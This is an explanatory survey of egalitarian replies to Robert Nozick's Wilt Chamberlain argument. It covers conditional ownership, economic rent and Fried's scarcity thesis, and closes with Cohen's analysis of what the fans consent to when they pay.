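# Egalitarian replies to Nozick's Wilt Chamberlain argument

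## The Chamberlain argument and the theory behind it

In political philosophy, the Wilt Chamberlain argument is a case against the view that justice requires wealth or income to follow a set distribution, such as an equal one. Robert Nozick (1938–2002), a Harvard philosopher, published it in his 1974 book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. He asked readers to imagine a society with whatever distribution they think just. A great many people then each pay the basketball star Wilt Chamberlain a little to watch him play, and he ends up richer than anyone else. Nozick argued that because nobody did anything wrong along the way, the new distribution is also just, so justice cannot consist in keeping to the old one. Egalitarians, who think that justice sets some limit to inequality, have disputed nearly every step of the argument.

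The book defends the minimal state, which only protects people against force, theft and fraud and enforces contracts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, Nozick had been a socialist as a student, and he took his starting point from John Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* (1971) permits inequalities only where they make the worst off as well off as possible. Both men rejected utilitarianism, the view that the right policy is the one with the greatest total well-being, because it lets gains to one person outweigh losses to another as though the two shared a single life. Nozick went further than Rawls, arguing that no conception of the social good, including an equal distribution, justifies imposing a sacrifice on someone for the sake of others. He never answered the large critical literature that followed, so other people wrote most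 of the libertarian side of the later debate.

### The entitlement theory

Nozick's chapter *Distributive Justice* (1974) begins by objecting to the phrase in its title, because "distribution" suggests that somebody hands things out, perhaps carelessly, and should now even up the shares. Nozick argues that nobody does this in a free society. People get things from each other through exchanges and gifts, and nobody decides the overall result, much as nobody distributes spouses where people choose whom to marry. He prefers the word "holdings", and asks what makes a person's holdings just.

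Nozick's answer is the entitlement theory, on which holdings are just if they came about in the right way. A principle of acquisition governs how people may come to own what nobody owned before, subject to the Lockean proviso that this must not leave others worse off in a specified way. A principle of transfer governs how holdings pass from one person to another, allowing sale and gift but not theft or fraud. A principle of rectification covers how to repair past injustice. In a world with no injustice to repair, a person would be entitled to a holding if and only if they acquired it justly or received it by a just transfer from someone entitled to it. A distribution is just when everyone is entitled to what they hold under it.

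Nozick does not spell out any of the three principles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a serious gap, because he never explains why some ways of getting a thing entitle a person to it and others do not, and relies on readers' intuitions to supply the principles' content.

The part of the theory that matters most for the Chamberlain case is Nozick's claim that "whatever arises from a just situation by just steps is itself just," which this report calls the preservation principle. He compares it with logic. Just transfers lead from just distributions only to just distributions, as correct rules of inference lead from true premises only to true conclusions, however many times one applies them. He also points out that the comparison fails in one respect. A conclusion is true if someone could have deduced it from true premises, whether or not anyone did, but the justice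 of a distribution depends on how it actually came about, not on whether it could have come about justly. A thief's victims might have given him their goods, but since they did not, the goods are not his. The comparison illustrates the preservation principle but hardly proves it, since an opponent may doubt that sales and gifts preserve justice in the way that valid inferences preserve truth.

### Historical, end-state and patterned principles

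The entitlement theory is a historical principle, meaning that whether a distribution is just depends on how it came about. Socialists can hold historical principles too, such as the old claim that workers are entitled to the full product of their labour. Nozick thinks that socialists who make this claim have the right kind of principle and are mistaken only about which entitlements production creates.

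An end-state principle, by contrast, judges a distribution by its structure at a time, whatever its history. "Everyone should have the same" is an example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a small worked case, with three possible divisions of income among three people:

| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First division | 12 | 10 | 9 | 31 |
| Second division | 4 | 22 | 13 | 39 |
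| Third division | 20 | 8 | 8 | 36 |

Someone who wants the largest total income picks the second division. An egalitarian picks the first, and so does a follower of Rawls, because its lowest income, 9, is higher than the lowest in either of the others. All three need only the numbers to choose. Suppose, however, that A works under slave-like conditions for one week a month in the first division, is B's slave with C as overseer in the second, and is free in the third. Most people would want to know this before choosing, but a principle based only on the numbers cannot take it into account.

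Patterned principles make just shares depend on some feature of people, such as need, merit or effort. Nozick's first example, distribution according to moral merit, is also historical because merit depends on what people have done, whereas "distribute according to I.Q." is patterned without being historical. Nozick observes that almost every familiar proposal fills in the blank in "to each according to his ...", but the entitlement theory does not. Under it some people receive wages, while others win at gambling, inherit, collect interest or find things, and no single feature of the recipients accounts for the result. Parts of the distribution will still follow patterns. The economist F. A. Hayek had noted that people in a market tend to receive in proportion to the benefit that others think they provide. Nozick accepts that this describes a large part of the distribution but denies that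 justice requires it. He summarizes his own view as "From each as they choose, to each as they are chosen," which he admits is a great simplification.

An egalitarian might try to build a pattern into the rules of transfer, for instance by proposing that a just transfer rule requires everyone above the mean income to give the excess to people below it. Nozick anticipates this move, calls it gimmicky, and replies that a proper definition of a transfer principle should exclude such obligatory transfers. From this point on, he also uses "pattern" more broadly to include end-state principles, so that a single argument can address both kinds of principle.

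### From D1 to D2

Nozick asks the reader to choose any distribution, such as perfect equality, and grants for the sake of argument that it is just. He calls it D1. Wilt Chamberlain, a free agent whom every team wants, then signs a contract that gives him 25 cents from the price of each ticket to a home game. The fans come cheerfully, and each drops the 25 cents into a separate box with Chamberlain's name on it. They could have spent the money on candy bars or the left-wing magazine *Dissent*. Over the season one million people attend, and Chamberlain receives $250,000, far above the average income and more than anyone else has. Nozick calls this new distribution D2 and asks whether Chamberlain is entitled to the money and, if D2 is unjust, why.

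Nozick also sets a version of the argument in a socialist society, where Chamberlain plays his assigned amount of basketball and then works overtime for pay. People would do this even if society met everyone's needs, because they want things beyond their needs. Nozick would like the resources of Harvard's Widener Library in his back yard, for example, which no society will provide to everyone who wants them. Someone could also melt down personal possessions to build a machine, then offer others a weekly philosophy lecture in return for cranking its handle. Private ownership of the means of production would thus arise in a socialist society unless it banned what Nozick calls "capitalist acts between consenting adults". The amount Chamberlain earns doesn't matter much. Weltman points out in *Robert Nozick's "Wilt Chamberlain" Argument for Libertarianism* that a story of this kind could produce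 whatever level of inequality one regards as too much.

Nozick puts several of his main steps as rhetorical questions, which makes the argument quick to read and rather harder to assess. Other philosophers have therefore written it out; Wendt (2011), in *Nozick's Wilt Chamberlain argument*, is one who does so in premise-and-conclusion form. A reconstruction that keeps close to the text runs as follows:

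1. The fans were entitled to their shares under D1.
2. Being entitled to a share includes having the right to transfer it.
3. The fans transferred part of their shares to Chamberlain voluntarily.
4. Third parties, the people who took no part in the exchange, still have the shares they had under D1.
5. Whatever arises from a just situation by just steps is itself just.
6. Therefore D2 is just.
7. D2 does not fit the pattern that D1 fitted, and D1 could have fitted any pattern, so justice requires no pattern.

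Premises 2, 3 and 4 are meant to establish that the payments were just, since the fans had the right to pay, they wanted to, and nobody else lost a share as a result. Premise 5 then carries the justice of D1 over to D2. Horowitz (2012), in *Justice*, a set of teaching notes from MIT, explains that 7 follows because D2 is just and differs from D1, so D1 cannot have been the only just distribution. That is enough to refute the view that only D1 is just. Whether the argument also refutes a less demanding view, such as a limit on how far holdings may drift from equality, depends on applying it again to a case that crosses the limit.

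Nozick lets his opponent choose D1 on any grounds, so he does not begin by assuming the entitlement theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore reads the argument as raising problems internal to patterned principles. If D1 and each payment were just, the opponent must explain how D2 became unjust, and repeating that D2 does not fit the pattern does not explain this. A second and worse problem is that the opponent objects when people use the shares they were given as a matter of justice. Fraser Institute's *How Liberty Upsets Patterns* (2023), a sympathetic restatement, argues that this objection is incoherent because people who may not dispose of their shares as they choose were, it seems, never really entitled to them. This is a strong charge against an egalitarian who grants full ownership under D1. However, it depends on premise 2, and describing D1 as the reader's favourite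 distribution does not settle what people may do with their shares in it.

The main replies divide according to the premise they attack.

- Against premises 1 and 2, some egalitarians argue that a just starting share may carry only limited rights, so that the fans could not pass on an unlimited title to the money.
- Against premise 3, others argue that fans who agree to pay for a game have not thereby agreed to the distribution that results.
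- Against premise 4, critics reply that third parties keep their dollars and may still lose, because what people can do with their holdings depends partly on what others hold.
- Against premise 5, they argue that steps with no injustice in them can add up to an unjust outcome.

Two further replies are not on the list. One is that private property restricts liberty as well as protecting it. The other uses Nozick's own conditions for just holdings to challenge the large fortunes his argument seems to allow.

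### Interference and liberty

Nozick also concludes from this story that a society can maintain a pattern only by continuously interfering with people's lives. The fans upset D1 in a single season, and if the government restores it, they will upset it again. The society must therefore either stop people from transferring resources as they wish or keep taking from some people what others chose to give them. Nozick argues that people could voluntarily avoid upsetting the pattern only if they all wanted the pattern more than anything that might disturb it, knew which of their own actions would disturb it, and coordinated those actions with those of distant strangers.

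He allows that some very weak patterns might survive free exchange, and he conjectures that any pattern is either unstable or one that the entitlement system would satisfy anyway. But he says that free exchange will, over time, upset any pattern with an egalitarian component. In a footnote, he leaves open the theoretical possibility that some unplanned process could keep bringing holdings back to a pattern.

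Nozick finds support in a result by the economist Amartya Sen. Suppose that a society has to rank four outcomes, W, X, Y and Z, and that having a right means having the power to settle the order of two of them. Person A has the right to order X and Y, and person B has the right to order Z and W. A prefers W to X, X to Y, and Y to Z. B prefers Y to Z, Z to W, and W to X. Both prefer W to X and Y to Z, so the social ranking must place W above X and Y above Z. A uses his right to place X above Y, which gives the order W, X, Y, Z. But B uses his right to place Z above W, which makes the ranking circular. Nozick avoids this problem by denying that rights are powers to settle part of the ranking. On his view, people exercise their rights first, which fixes some features of the world, and society then chooses among the outcomes that remain. If entitlements to holdings are rights to dispose of them,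 a pattern can apply only to what the owners' choices have left open.

Nozick's case against patterns thus has two strands, which readers easily confuse. In *Robert Nozick and Wilt Chamberlain*, a chapter that aims to refute Nozick's argument as an argument against socialism, Cohen (1995) distinguishes the claim that enforcing a pattern is unjust from the claim that enforcing it reduces liberty, whether or not doing so is just. The numbered argument supports the first claim, and the point about interference supports the second. The two claims need different answers. An egalitarian could admit that a pattern reduces liberty somewhat and hold that justice is worth the loss, a response that the Fraser Institute also recognises, but this would leave the first claim unanswered. Equally, showing that D2 is unjust would not by itself show that preventing it leaves people as free as before. Cohen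 disputes both claims, and his subtitle, "how patterns preserve liberty", reverses the heading of Nozick's section.

### Hume's version of 1751

Henley, in *Hume's "Wilt Chamberlain Argument" and taxation* (2020), finds the argument in David Hume's *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*, published more than two centuries before Nozick's version. Philosophers have usually credited Nozick with inventing it.

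In *Of Justice*, Hume imagines a rational creature who knows nothing about human nature and has to choose rules of property. The creature first thinks of giving the most to the most virtuous, but this fails because people cannot agree on who the most virtuous are. Equality looks better, and Hume concedes that departures from it take more satisfaction from the poor than they add to the rich. But equality is hard to maintain. However equal possessions are at the start, people's "different degrees of art, care, and industry will immediately break that equality". If the authorities suppress those differences, they reduce the whole society to poverty. If they watch for each new inequality and punish it, they need powers that soon turn into tyranny. Hume adds that in a society of perfect equals, it is hard to see who would have the standing to use such powers.

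Henley holds that the insight is precisely the same in Hume and Nozick. This seems right about the interference that equality requires, but less so about the justice of D2. Hume's inequality comes from differences in skill and effort and does not depend on a million people choosing to pay one person. Nor does he argue that justice passes from one distribution to the next. He thinks the rules of property exist because they are useful, and he justifies even the right to transfer property by consent by the commerce it encourages. He therefore objects to enforced equality because of its consequences, and this objection has little force against measures whose consequences are mild.

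Henley thus draws a conclusion from Hume that Nozick would have rejected. In Hume's framework, property is a convention that societies develop over time and may change by law. Courts must apply the rules strictly (a poor debtor has to repay even a rich miser), but the rules can include taxes. Chamberlain earned his living in a country where moderately redistributive taxation was long established, so on this view part of each dollar was never his. In Henley's version of the example, fans drop three of every four quarters into a box for Chamberlain and the fourth into a box for the United States Treasury. A follower of Nozick will object that rights come before law and limit what it may do, so a tax can be both old and unjust. The dispute is then about where property comes from, and it can't be settled by observing that free people upset equal shares, since both sides accept this. Henley concludes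 that Hume's argument supports moderate redistribution under general laws, with rates that still leave people reason to work and invent. He thinks only experience can show how steep those rates can become before they do harm.

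## What rights the starting shares carry and what Chamberlain may keep

Choosing D1 settles how much each person has but not what they may do with it. An owner may have the right to use a thing, lend it, give it away, sell it, leave it to an heir and hold it free of tax, and a person can have some of these rights without the others. For example, someone with ten years left on a lease can sell the lease, but the buyer gets only those ten years in the house.

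Thomas Nagel raised this difficulty in "Libertarianism Without Foundations", a 1975 review in the *Yale Law Journal*. He objected that Nozick treats D1 as a distribution of absolute ownership, when no egalitarian would distribute shares on those terms. Egalitarians would attach conditions to people's holdings, such as liability to taxes that limit inequality, and leave people free to use and exchange their holdings within those conditions. Cohen later took up the objection.

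Suppose D1 comes with a rule that anyone who receives more than $50,000 in a year owes half of the excess in tax. The fans pay Chamberlain $250,000, as they are entitled to. He then owes $100,000 and keeps $150,000. Nozick would say that the state has taken money that the fans gave to Chamberlain. On Nagel's view, the fans never had a tax-free title to give. Chamberlain received the money with a tax debt attached, so the state takes nothing that was fully his when it collects the debt. An egalitarian who says this can even accept the preservation principle, because if D1's rules require Chamberlain to pay the tax, a distribution in which he keeps everything did not arise by just steps.

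Rawls's theory makes shares conditional in this way. In a passage quoted in *What Does Wilt Chamberlain Owe to Society?* (Jankovic and Block 2022), he writes that citizens who take part in social cooperation understand that their property is subject to the taxes that existing institutions are known to impose. Jankovic and Block defend Nozick in the *Journal of Libertarian Studies*, yet they call this a plausible defence of the ordinary redistribution that welfare states carry out. In *The Unwritten Theory of Justice*, Barbara Fried (2011) points out that Rawls's basic liberties include a right to hold personal property, but that he refused to add private ownership of anything else. Libertarians have complained that his list also leaves out the freedom to buy and sell, to employ people and to invest. A follower of Rawls who chooses D1 therefore chooses conditional shares from the start, rather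 than inventing the conditions later to escape Nozick's example.

### Nozick's two questions

Nozick asks whether people who were entitled to dispose of their resources under D1 were not also entitled to give them to Chamberlain or exchange them with him. He does not argue at this point that their ownership was absolute. Cohen considers two readings of the question. If it is rhetorical, Nozick is asserting that D1 gave people an unlimited right to enrich Chamberlain, which his opponent denies, and so he begs the question. If he is really asking, readers can answer for themselves. A reader who answers "no", or "yes, within limits", has so far been given no reason to reconsider, so the argument is inconclusive.

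Most readers probably feel some pull towards "yes", at least while they think about one fan and one quarter, but that feeling has more than one possible explanation. A handout from MIT OpenCourseWare suggests that students ask whether Nozick's principle of transfer correctly explains why the Chamberlain case seems just. Someone might think the payments are innocent because people should have wide control over small sums of their own money. Conditional ownership also gives them that control, so the intuition does not support Nozick's explanation over Nagel's.

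Nozick also asks of each person's share, "what was it for if not to do something with?" This is a fair challenge, since a share that nobody may use is hardly a share. How much it proves depends on which uses the conditions on a share rule out. The table compares full ownership with two kinds of conditional share, one taxed when large sums reach a single person and one that works like a personal ration.

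| Use of the share | Full ownership | Tax on large receipts | Personal ration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consume it oneself | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Give some to a friend | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pay 25 cents to see Chamberlain | Yes | Yes | No |
| Help to make Chamberlain rich, free of tax | Yes | No | No |

Nozick's question is a serious objection to the ration, because people want to trade what they have for what they like better, and a ban on all trade removes much of the point of having a share. It is a weak objection to the tax, because the fans can still do nearly everything they wanted to do, including watch the game. They lose only the last use in the table, and few of them went to the arena for that purpose.

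The stricter the pattern egalitarians want to preserve, the stricter the conditions they must place on ownership. Under a rule of exact equality, the fans may pay Chamberlain, but the state must then take back any money that leaves him with more than everyone else. If he plays for the money, he will stay at home, and the fans' right to pay him will be worth almost nothing. Conditional ownership is therefore a good reply for egalitarians who want to limit inequality, but it is weaker if they want to abolish it.

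### Shares that change in size

In *What's Really Wrong with the Wilt Chamberlain Argument?* (2011), the writer Julian Sanchez, who had just defended Nozick against a hostile article in *Slate*, set out the objections he thought a fairer critic could have made. He argues that a right to a share is different from a right to the particular things that make up the share at one moment. For example, a yoga studio member with a right to an equal share of the floor has less room when more people arrive and more when the owner enlarges the building, but neither change wrongs the member.

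The same holds for wealth. Suppose ten people share $1,000 equally and an eleventh is born. Each of the ten must give up $9.09 so that all eleven can have $90.91. Nobody acted unjustly by having a child, and nobody loses anything that justice guaranteed, because each of the ten was only ever owed an equal fraction of the total. Sanchez adds that some egalitarians think people are entitled to a share of what society produces over time. On that view, no single allocation could satisfy the principle, so Nozick cannot start by assuming that D1 does. Sanchez concedes that it still seems absurd to call it unjust when people use their shares in ways that upset the pattern, but he thinks the example loses much of its appeal once the reader stops treating a right to a share as ownership of a particular sum of money.

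Sanchez also suspects Nozick of begging the question in a second place. Nozick dismissed as a gimmick any rule of transfer that makes people pass on part of their gains, and Sanchez finds it hard to see what entitles him to do this against someone who believes in such a rule. The libertarian philosopher Matt Zwolinski replied in a comment on the post that one person's question-begging may be another's *reductio*, an argument that refutes a view by drawing an unacceptable consequence from it. Perhaps Nozick just wants readers to see that a theory which condemns the fans' payments is implausible. But Zwolinski added that an egalitarian need not condemn them. The payments could be perfectly innocent and still give rise to a claim for redistribution, which the state would meet through the tax code. He thought this sounded much less damning than "continuous interference", and Sanchez agreed with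 basically all of his comment. The *reductio* therefore works only against egalitarians who would forbid the payments rather than allow them and tax the result.

Nozick's own state also interferes continuously. Sanchez observes that a minimal state has to police property, undo frauds and raise money for its work. Fried reports that most libertarians who accept a state at all accept its power to levy compulsory taxes, at least to fund public goods. So owners in their preferred society also hold property subject to tax. Libertarians can reply that a tax for police and courts pays for the protection of everyone's rights, whereas a redistributive tax moves property from some people to others. The two taxes do differ in purpose, but a libertarian who draws this distinction has conceded that property can carry some liability to tax, and has to explain why this liability and no other is compatible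 with ownership.

### What Nagel conceded

In his review, Nagel went beyond the Chamberlain example and complained that Nozick starts from "the unargued premise that individuals have certain inviolable rights". An article from FEE, a libertarian educational foundation, calls this perhaps the strangest of the standard criticisms, because Nozick tries to support libertarian rights by appealing to values other people share.

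Some forty years later, the publisher asked Nagel to write the foreword to a new edition of the book. Mark Friedman's *ASU Turns Forty, and Thomas Nagel Recants…Sort Of*, a libertarian commentary on the foreword, describes how far Nagel's views had shifted. By 1995 Nagel had credited Nozick as one of the first philosophers to see that it can be wrong to harm one person even to prevent greater harm to others. In the foreword he called Nozick's account of rights as limits on what anyone may do, rather than goals to promote, "of fundamental philosophical importance", whether or not one agrees that the particular rights Nozick listed have absolute priority. But he kept his view of property, writing that modern liberals do not count an unlimited natural right to acquire and dispose of property among the basic inviolable rights.

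Nagel's objection to the Chamberlain argument depends only on the part of his view that he kept. A person can have rights that no majority may override, over speech or sexual life for instance, and still hold money on terms that include taxation. Friedman thinks this combination is arbitrary. Nagel had opposed the censorship of hate speech by appealing to "a morally protected sphere of mental autonomy", and Friedman asks why that sphere does not also cover decisions about what to do with our resources. He argues that whatever feature of competent adults protects their opinions must also protect their spending.

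Friedman's challenge does shift some burden onto Nagel, who needs to explain why some choices get so much more protection than others. But as a defence of the Chamberlain argument, it assumes that the resources are fully ours. Unlike their opinions, the fans' quarters are theirs because D1 allotted them, and how fully the fans own that money is the matter in dispute. Friedman's argument fits Chamberlain better than it fits the fans, because D1 did not allot his height and skill. A libertarian might therefore give up absolute ownership of the starting shares and argue from Chamberlain's ownership of himself and his labour.

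### The right to give and the right to keep

That argument needs a premise about the person who receives the money. Even if the fans own their quarters absolutely, so that nobody may stop them from parting with them, this does not settle whether Chamberlain may keep everything the market will pay for his talent, since a tax on his receipts prevents no fan from paying. Fried's *Wilt Chamberlain Revisited* (1995) is the best-known article on the recipient's side of the exchange.

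Fried appears to argue on Nozick's own terms, starting from the view of the philosopher John Locke (1632–1704) that people come to own things through their labour. *“Wilt Chamberlain Revisited” Revisited* (2015), Jankovic and Block's critical reply to her in the journal *Libertarian Papers*, summarises her thesis that owners have a right to the physical things they own but not to the "surplus value" of those things, because this value comes from some kind of scarcity rather than from the owner's labour. On this view, a tall man who has practised for years has a Lockean claim to the results of the practice, but he did not make himself tall, and he is not the reason that a million people like basketball or that nobody else plays as he does. The paper quotes Fried's conclusion that Chamberlain may not keep all the money, since he did not earn his talents and can exploit them "only because of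 the society in which he lives".

Fried also varies the example. In the version that Jankovic and Block report, Chamberlain buys land in Manhattan for $10,000, and its value rises to $250,000 through changes he doesn't control. The land is then worth as much as the basketball player's earnings, but readers lose the sense that he worked for it. Fried suspects that Nozick picked a Black sports star with superb skills because his opponents would be reluctant to object to such a man's earnings. Sanchez has the opposite impression, that Nozick chose a hard case for himself. He says that Chamberlain was then the standard example of an overpaid celebrity and had made news with a record salary of exactly $250,000. Whatever Nozick's motive, the land example is useful because it separates payment for scarcity from payment for work, which the basketball example combines.

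Nozick complains that people discussing inheritance ask whether there should be a right to inherit but seldom whether there should be a right to bequeath. He suggests that someone who holds a thing may also have the right to choose another person to hold it instead. If so, a tax on Chamberlain wrongs the fans, who chose that he should have the money. This argument is persuasive for gifts. A grandmother who leaves her savings to a grandchild wants the grandchild to have them, so a tax partly defeats her purpose. But a fan mainly wants to see the game, and sees all of it however much Chamberlain takes home. The separate box with Chamberlain's name on it makes a purchase look rather like a gift, and without the box it would be harder to think that taxing him thwarts the people who paid.

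*“Wilt Chamberlain Revisited” Revisited* contends that Fried's conclusion does not follow from the Lockean and Nozickian principles that she accepts. The objection has some force, because nothing in Nozick's principle of transfer separates the right to a thing from the right to its market price, so Fried has to draw that separation from her reading of Locke. But the paper also responds to the worry that "ownership" has no determinate content by giving up the search for an essential concept of ownership. If there is no such concept, libertarians cannot derive a right to the full market price merely from Chamberlain's ownership of his talent, and Fried cannot derive the limit she wants from it either. Both sides need a substantive argument about which rights owners should have.

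### How much of the pay is rent

Fried's surplus value overlaps with what economists call economic rent, the part of a payment above the least that would have induced the recipient to do the work. Suppose Chamberlain would play the season for $50,000. With a million fans, that is 5 cents from each. The other 20 cents from each fan, $200,000 in all, is economic rent. If the state taxes away the $200,000 and sends every fan 20 cents, Chamberlain still plays, because he keeps the $50,000 he would have played for. He finishes the season $50,000 above his starting share, and each fan sees the same games but finishes 5 cents below theirs instead of 25. The distribution stays much closer to D1 than D2 was, without the state forbidding any exchange.

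Nozick's claim that taxing earnings is on a par with forced labour also fits this example badly, whatever its merits in other cases. Chamberlain would choose to play the same number of games for $50,000 as for $250,000, so the tax does not make him work longer. A libertarian can still say that the money was his, but that assumes the claim in dispute.

Mulligan (2018), in *Do People Deserve their Economic Rents?*, argues that people do not deserve their economic rents and that confiscating them would not be unjust. His example is the baseball pitcher Clayton Kershaw, whose salary of $33 million he takes to be mostly rent. Sport and entertainment produce large rents because a small difference in skill can bring an enormous difference in reward. Listeners anywhere can buy a star singer's recording as easily as they can hear a local musician, so singers who are only slightly less talented earn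 almost nothing. Mulligan thinks stars deserve a premium in proportion to their greater ability, but not the part of their pay that comes from weak competition.

A follower of Nozick can accept all this and keep the entitlement theory, because the theory does not say that people deserve their holdings. Mulligan himself distinguishes entitlement from desert with the example of an executive on a €50 million contract who becomes a lazy drunkard and bankrupts the company. The executive is entitled to the money but does not deserve it. Mulligan concludes that the contract was a bad one, but for Nozick, holdings are just if people are entitled to them. Mulligan's principle is also patterned, since it ties income to people's contributions and characters. His argument from desert therefore cannot be the first step in an answer to Nozick. Fried's argument can, because she begins from a theory of how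 people come to own things.

Rent is also harder to measure than the example suggests, because it depends on the person's alternatives, and these depend partly on what other people want. Mulligan imagines a worker who values an hour of leisure at €100. If one company offers €121 an hour and there is no other job, €21 of the wage is rent. Once a second company offers €120, only €1 of the same wage is rent. If a rival team would pay Chamberlain $240,000, his present team could cut his pay by only $10,000 and still keep him, although he would go on playing basketball for $200,000 less if he had no better offer. A tax that applied to every team could therefore take the $200,000 without making him quit, but if a single city imposed it, he would leave for another team.

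Mulligan notes that Kershaw would not have practised his curveball year after year without expecting a return, and that compensation for this investment is not rent. Chamberlain, already trained, may be willing to play this season for $50,000, but he might not have trained so hard if he had expected to earn that wage throughout his career. If the state took everything above $50,000, this season's games would still go ahead, but fewer children might train to become players.

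In practice the state does not know the minimum Chamberlain would play for, and he has good reason to exaggerate it if asked. Suppose the state knows only that the minimum is equally likely to be $50,000, $100,000 or $150,000. Suppose also that it must announce a flat tax rate on his $250,000 before he decides whether to play.

| Tax rate | What he keeps | Tax if he plays | Chance that he plays | Average revenue |
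|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $50,000 | $200,000 | 1 in 3 | $66,667 |
| 60% | $100,000 | $150,000 | 2 in 3 | $100,000 |
| 40% | $150,000 | $100,000 | Certain | $100,000 |

At the rate that captured all the rent in the original example, Chamberlain now refuses to play two times out of three, and the tax raises the least money. The 40% rate raises as much on average as the 60% rate, and he always plays. It may also leave him with a good deal of rent. If his minimum is $50,000, he keeps $100,000 more than he needed. An egalitarian who cannot observe the least that people would work for therefore has a reason to accept considerable inequality. That reason rests on incentives and limited information, and it gives Chamberlain no right to the extra money. If the state later found a better way to estimate what he would play for, it could raise the rate without wronging him.

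### Whether anyone else has a better claim

Jankovic and Block defend Chamberlain's claim to his earnings mainly by attacking everyone else's. They take Fried to be saying that Chamberlain owes society for the roads, schools and arenas that helped make him rich. They reply that the fans use the same roads, so a surcharge on Chamberlain alone would charge him for using public goods more successfully than other people. They call this a disguised tax on talent. They also doubt that anyone could identify the debtor. When a Walmart lorry carries cheap goods from New York to Chicago, the driver, the suppliers and the shoppers benefit from the public road as well as the owners, so it is not obvious why the owners' profit alone should bear the cost.

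These doubts about a debt for infrastructure are reasonable, but they weaken the thesis about scarcity less, because it does not depend on who used the roads. Chamberlain's talent would still be scarce even if he paid the full cost of every road and school he had ever used.

In another objection, Jankovic and Block use the land example to ask whether a state that may take unearned gains must also compensate people for unearned losses. Suppose Chamberlain buys a house for $250,000 and crime in the area wipes out 80% of its value. Jankovic and Block think it would be absurd to make taxpayers compensate him for the $200,000. Yet a rule under which everyone shares both the gains and the losses from changes in scarcity would be consistent. The difficulty with it is practical, since people who do not bear their own losses have less reason to be careful about what they buy.

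Jankovic and Block also imagine that Chamberlain invents a device that steals tiny amounts from everyone, unnoticed, until he has $250,000. They ask how an order to return the stolen money would differ from a 95% tax on the same sum honestly earned. For an egalitarian of Nagel's kind, the difference is considerable, because the thief has done wrong and never had any title to the money, while the player has done nothing wrong and holds a good title that is subject to tax. Still, a 95% tax would leave the player with $12,500, far below the $50,000 for which he would play in the earlier example, so someone who defends taxes on rent has no reason to support that rate.

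Their central argument is that showing Chamberlain has no right to the surplus does not show that anyone else has a right to it. The land speculator did nothing to earn his gain, but neither did anybody else. If nobody deserves the money, they say, it follows only that tax officials should make Chamberlain burn it or throw it in a river. But a society can still adopt a rule for allocating something to which nobody has a prior claim. Letting the holder keep it is one such rule, and it needs a defence like any other.

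In the basketball case, though, their argument shows that the concept of rent does not settle how to divide the gain from the exchange. The fans who paid the $200,000 are the obvious people to receive it, but they may have gained from the exchange too. Suppose a fan would gladly have given Chamberlain a dollar and had to give only a quarter. That fan has gained 75 cents. If Chamberlain has no right to the $200,000 because he would have played without it, the fan seems to have no better right to the 75 cents, having been willing to pay them. By that test, the gain belongs to neither side. An egalitarian can divide it by the rules attached to D1, which favour whatever keeps shares closer to the pattern. The case for sending the 20 cents back to the fans then rests on those rules, and the calculation of rent shows only how much the state can send back before Chamberlain stops playing.

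## What the fans agree to when they pay

Even if the fans own their quarters outright, Nozick's argument still needs the claim that they moved from D1 to D2 voluntarily. Nobody threatened or cheated them, but it is less clear what they agreed to. Nozick writes in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* that each fan "chose to give twenty-five cents of their money to Chamberlain", and then describes people as moving voluntarily from one distribution to the other. Cohen objects that a person can be willing to pay 25 cents to watch Chamberlain play without being willing that Chamberlain should receive the money. A fan might be glad that a million people each pay a quarter and see the games, and still be sorry that Chamberlain ends the season with $250,000. These attitudes are consistent because a fan can want to see the games without wanting Chamberlain to have the fortune.

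Fans drop their quarters into a box with Chamberlain's name on it, so they know where their own money is going, which answers part of the objection. But by the end of the season the box holds a million quarters, and each fan decided about only a few of them at most. Fans may dislike the total because a fortune gives its owner power, which is Cohen's own reason, or because they like living among equals. Either reason is enough to show that choosing to pay Chamberlain is different from agreeing to the total he receives.

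Cohen admits that people in market societies seldom care who ends up with the money they spend. He calls this lack of concern irrational, and he thinks Nozick's story relies on readers' familiarity with it.

### How much the fans would have to know

Anyone who holds that consent makes an outcome just has to specify how much the consenting people must know about that outcome. Cohen considers several conditions. Under each one, the result is just if people start from a just situation and their transactions meet the condition. If the transactions don't meet it, the result may still be just, but the condition gives no reason to call it just.

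The most permissive condition requires only that the transactions be fully voluntary. In *Can Libertarianism Sustain a Fraud Standard?*, Child describes the usual libertarian version, which says that adults of normal capacities must be free to make any market transaction that involves no force or fraud. Almost everything that a lawful market produces meets this condition. Cohen thinks it allows too much, including the sale of a diamond that both parties take for glass, and slavery entered by contract.

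The ban on fraud is awkward for a libertarian who thinks knowledge is irrelevant to valid consent. If a dealer lies about a car's mileage, the buyer's agreement doesn't count, even though nobody forced the buyer to sign. So a false belief can invalidate consent, at least when the other party caused it. Libertarians can reply that the dealer did something wrong, whereas nobody does wrong when a buyer is merely unlucky. This explains why the unlucky buyer has no complaint against the seller, but not why an agreement based on a mistake should make the result just.

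Cohen's strictest condition is that everyone would still have agreed if they had known the results. He finds it plausible, but few market outcomes meet it. For example, a woman might sign a five-year lease on a record shop just before listeners stop buying records, and go bankrupt. She would not have signed if she had known, so under this condition her voluntary signature does not make her bankruptcy just.

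Cohen argues that full foresight is incompatible with a continuing market, which limits how far better information could satisfy the condition. If everybody knew on 1 January how every possible deal would turn out over the coming year, the woman would refuse the lease. The landlord, having foreseen this, would already have made other plans, and so would the people whose plans depended on the landlord's. Once nobody was left with a deal they would regret, they could sign all the year's contracts that same day. After that they would only carry out the contracts, and prices would not change in response to news because there would be no news. Nozick himself praises the market for collecting widely scattered information and passing it on through prices, but prices can do this only while most people lack the information.

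A less demanding condition is that people know the probabilities. Suppose a thousand people put $10 each into a pot and one of them, drawn at random, takes the $10,000. The other 999 would not have bought tickets if they had known the result, but they knew the odds and can hardly complain. Most business is unlike this lottery because nobody knows the odds, though a defender of the market might call it the same kind of gamble. Lottery organisers fix the odds in advance, but the record shop's chances depended on inventions and on other people's later choices, so no one could have given the woman a reliable figure when she signed.

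The last condition requires only that the parties know the immediate upshot, meaning what each gives and gets. This excludes the diamond sold as glass and allows most ordinary purchases. It is probably what people usually mean by an informed sale. But it doesn't require the parties to know any later effects, and Chamberlain's fortune is a later effect, since the immediate upshot of each payment is only that he has another 25 cents.

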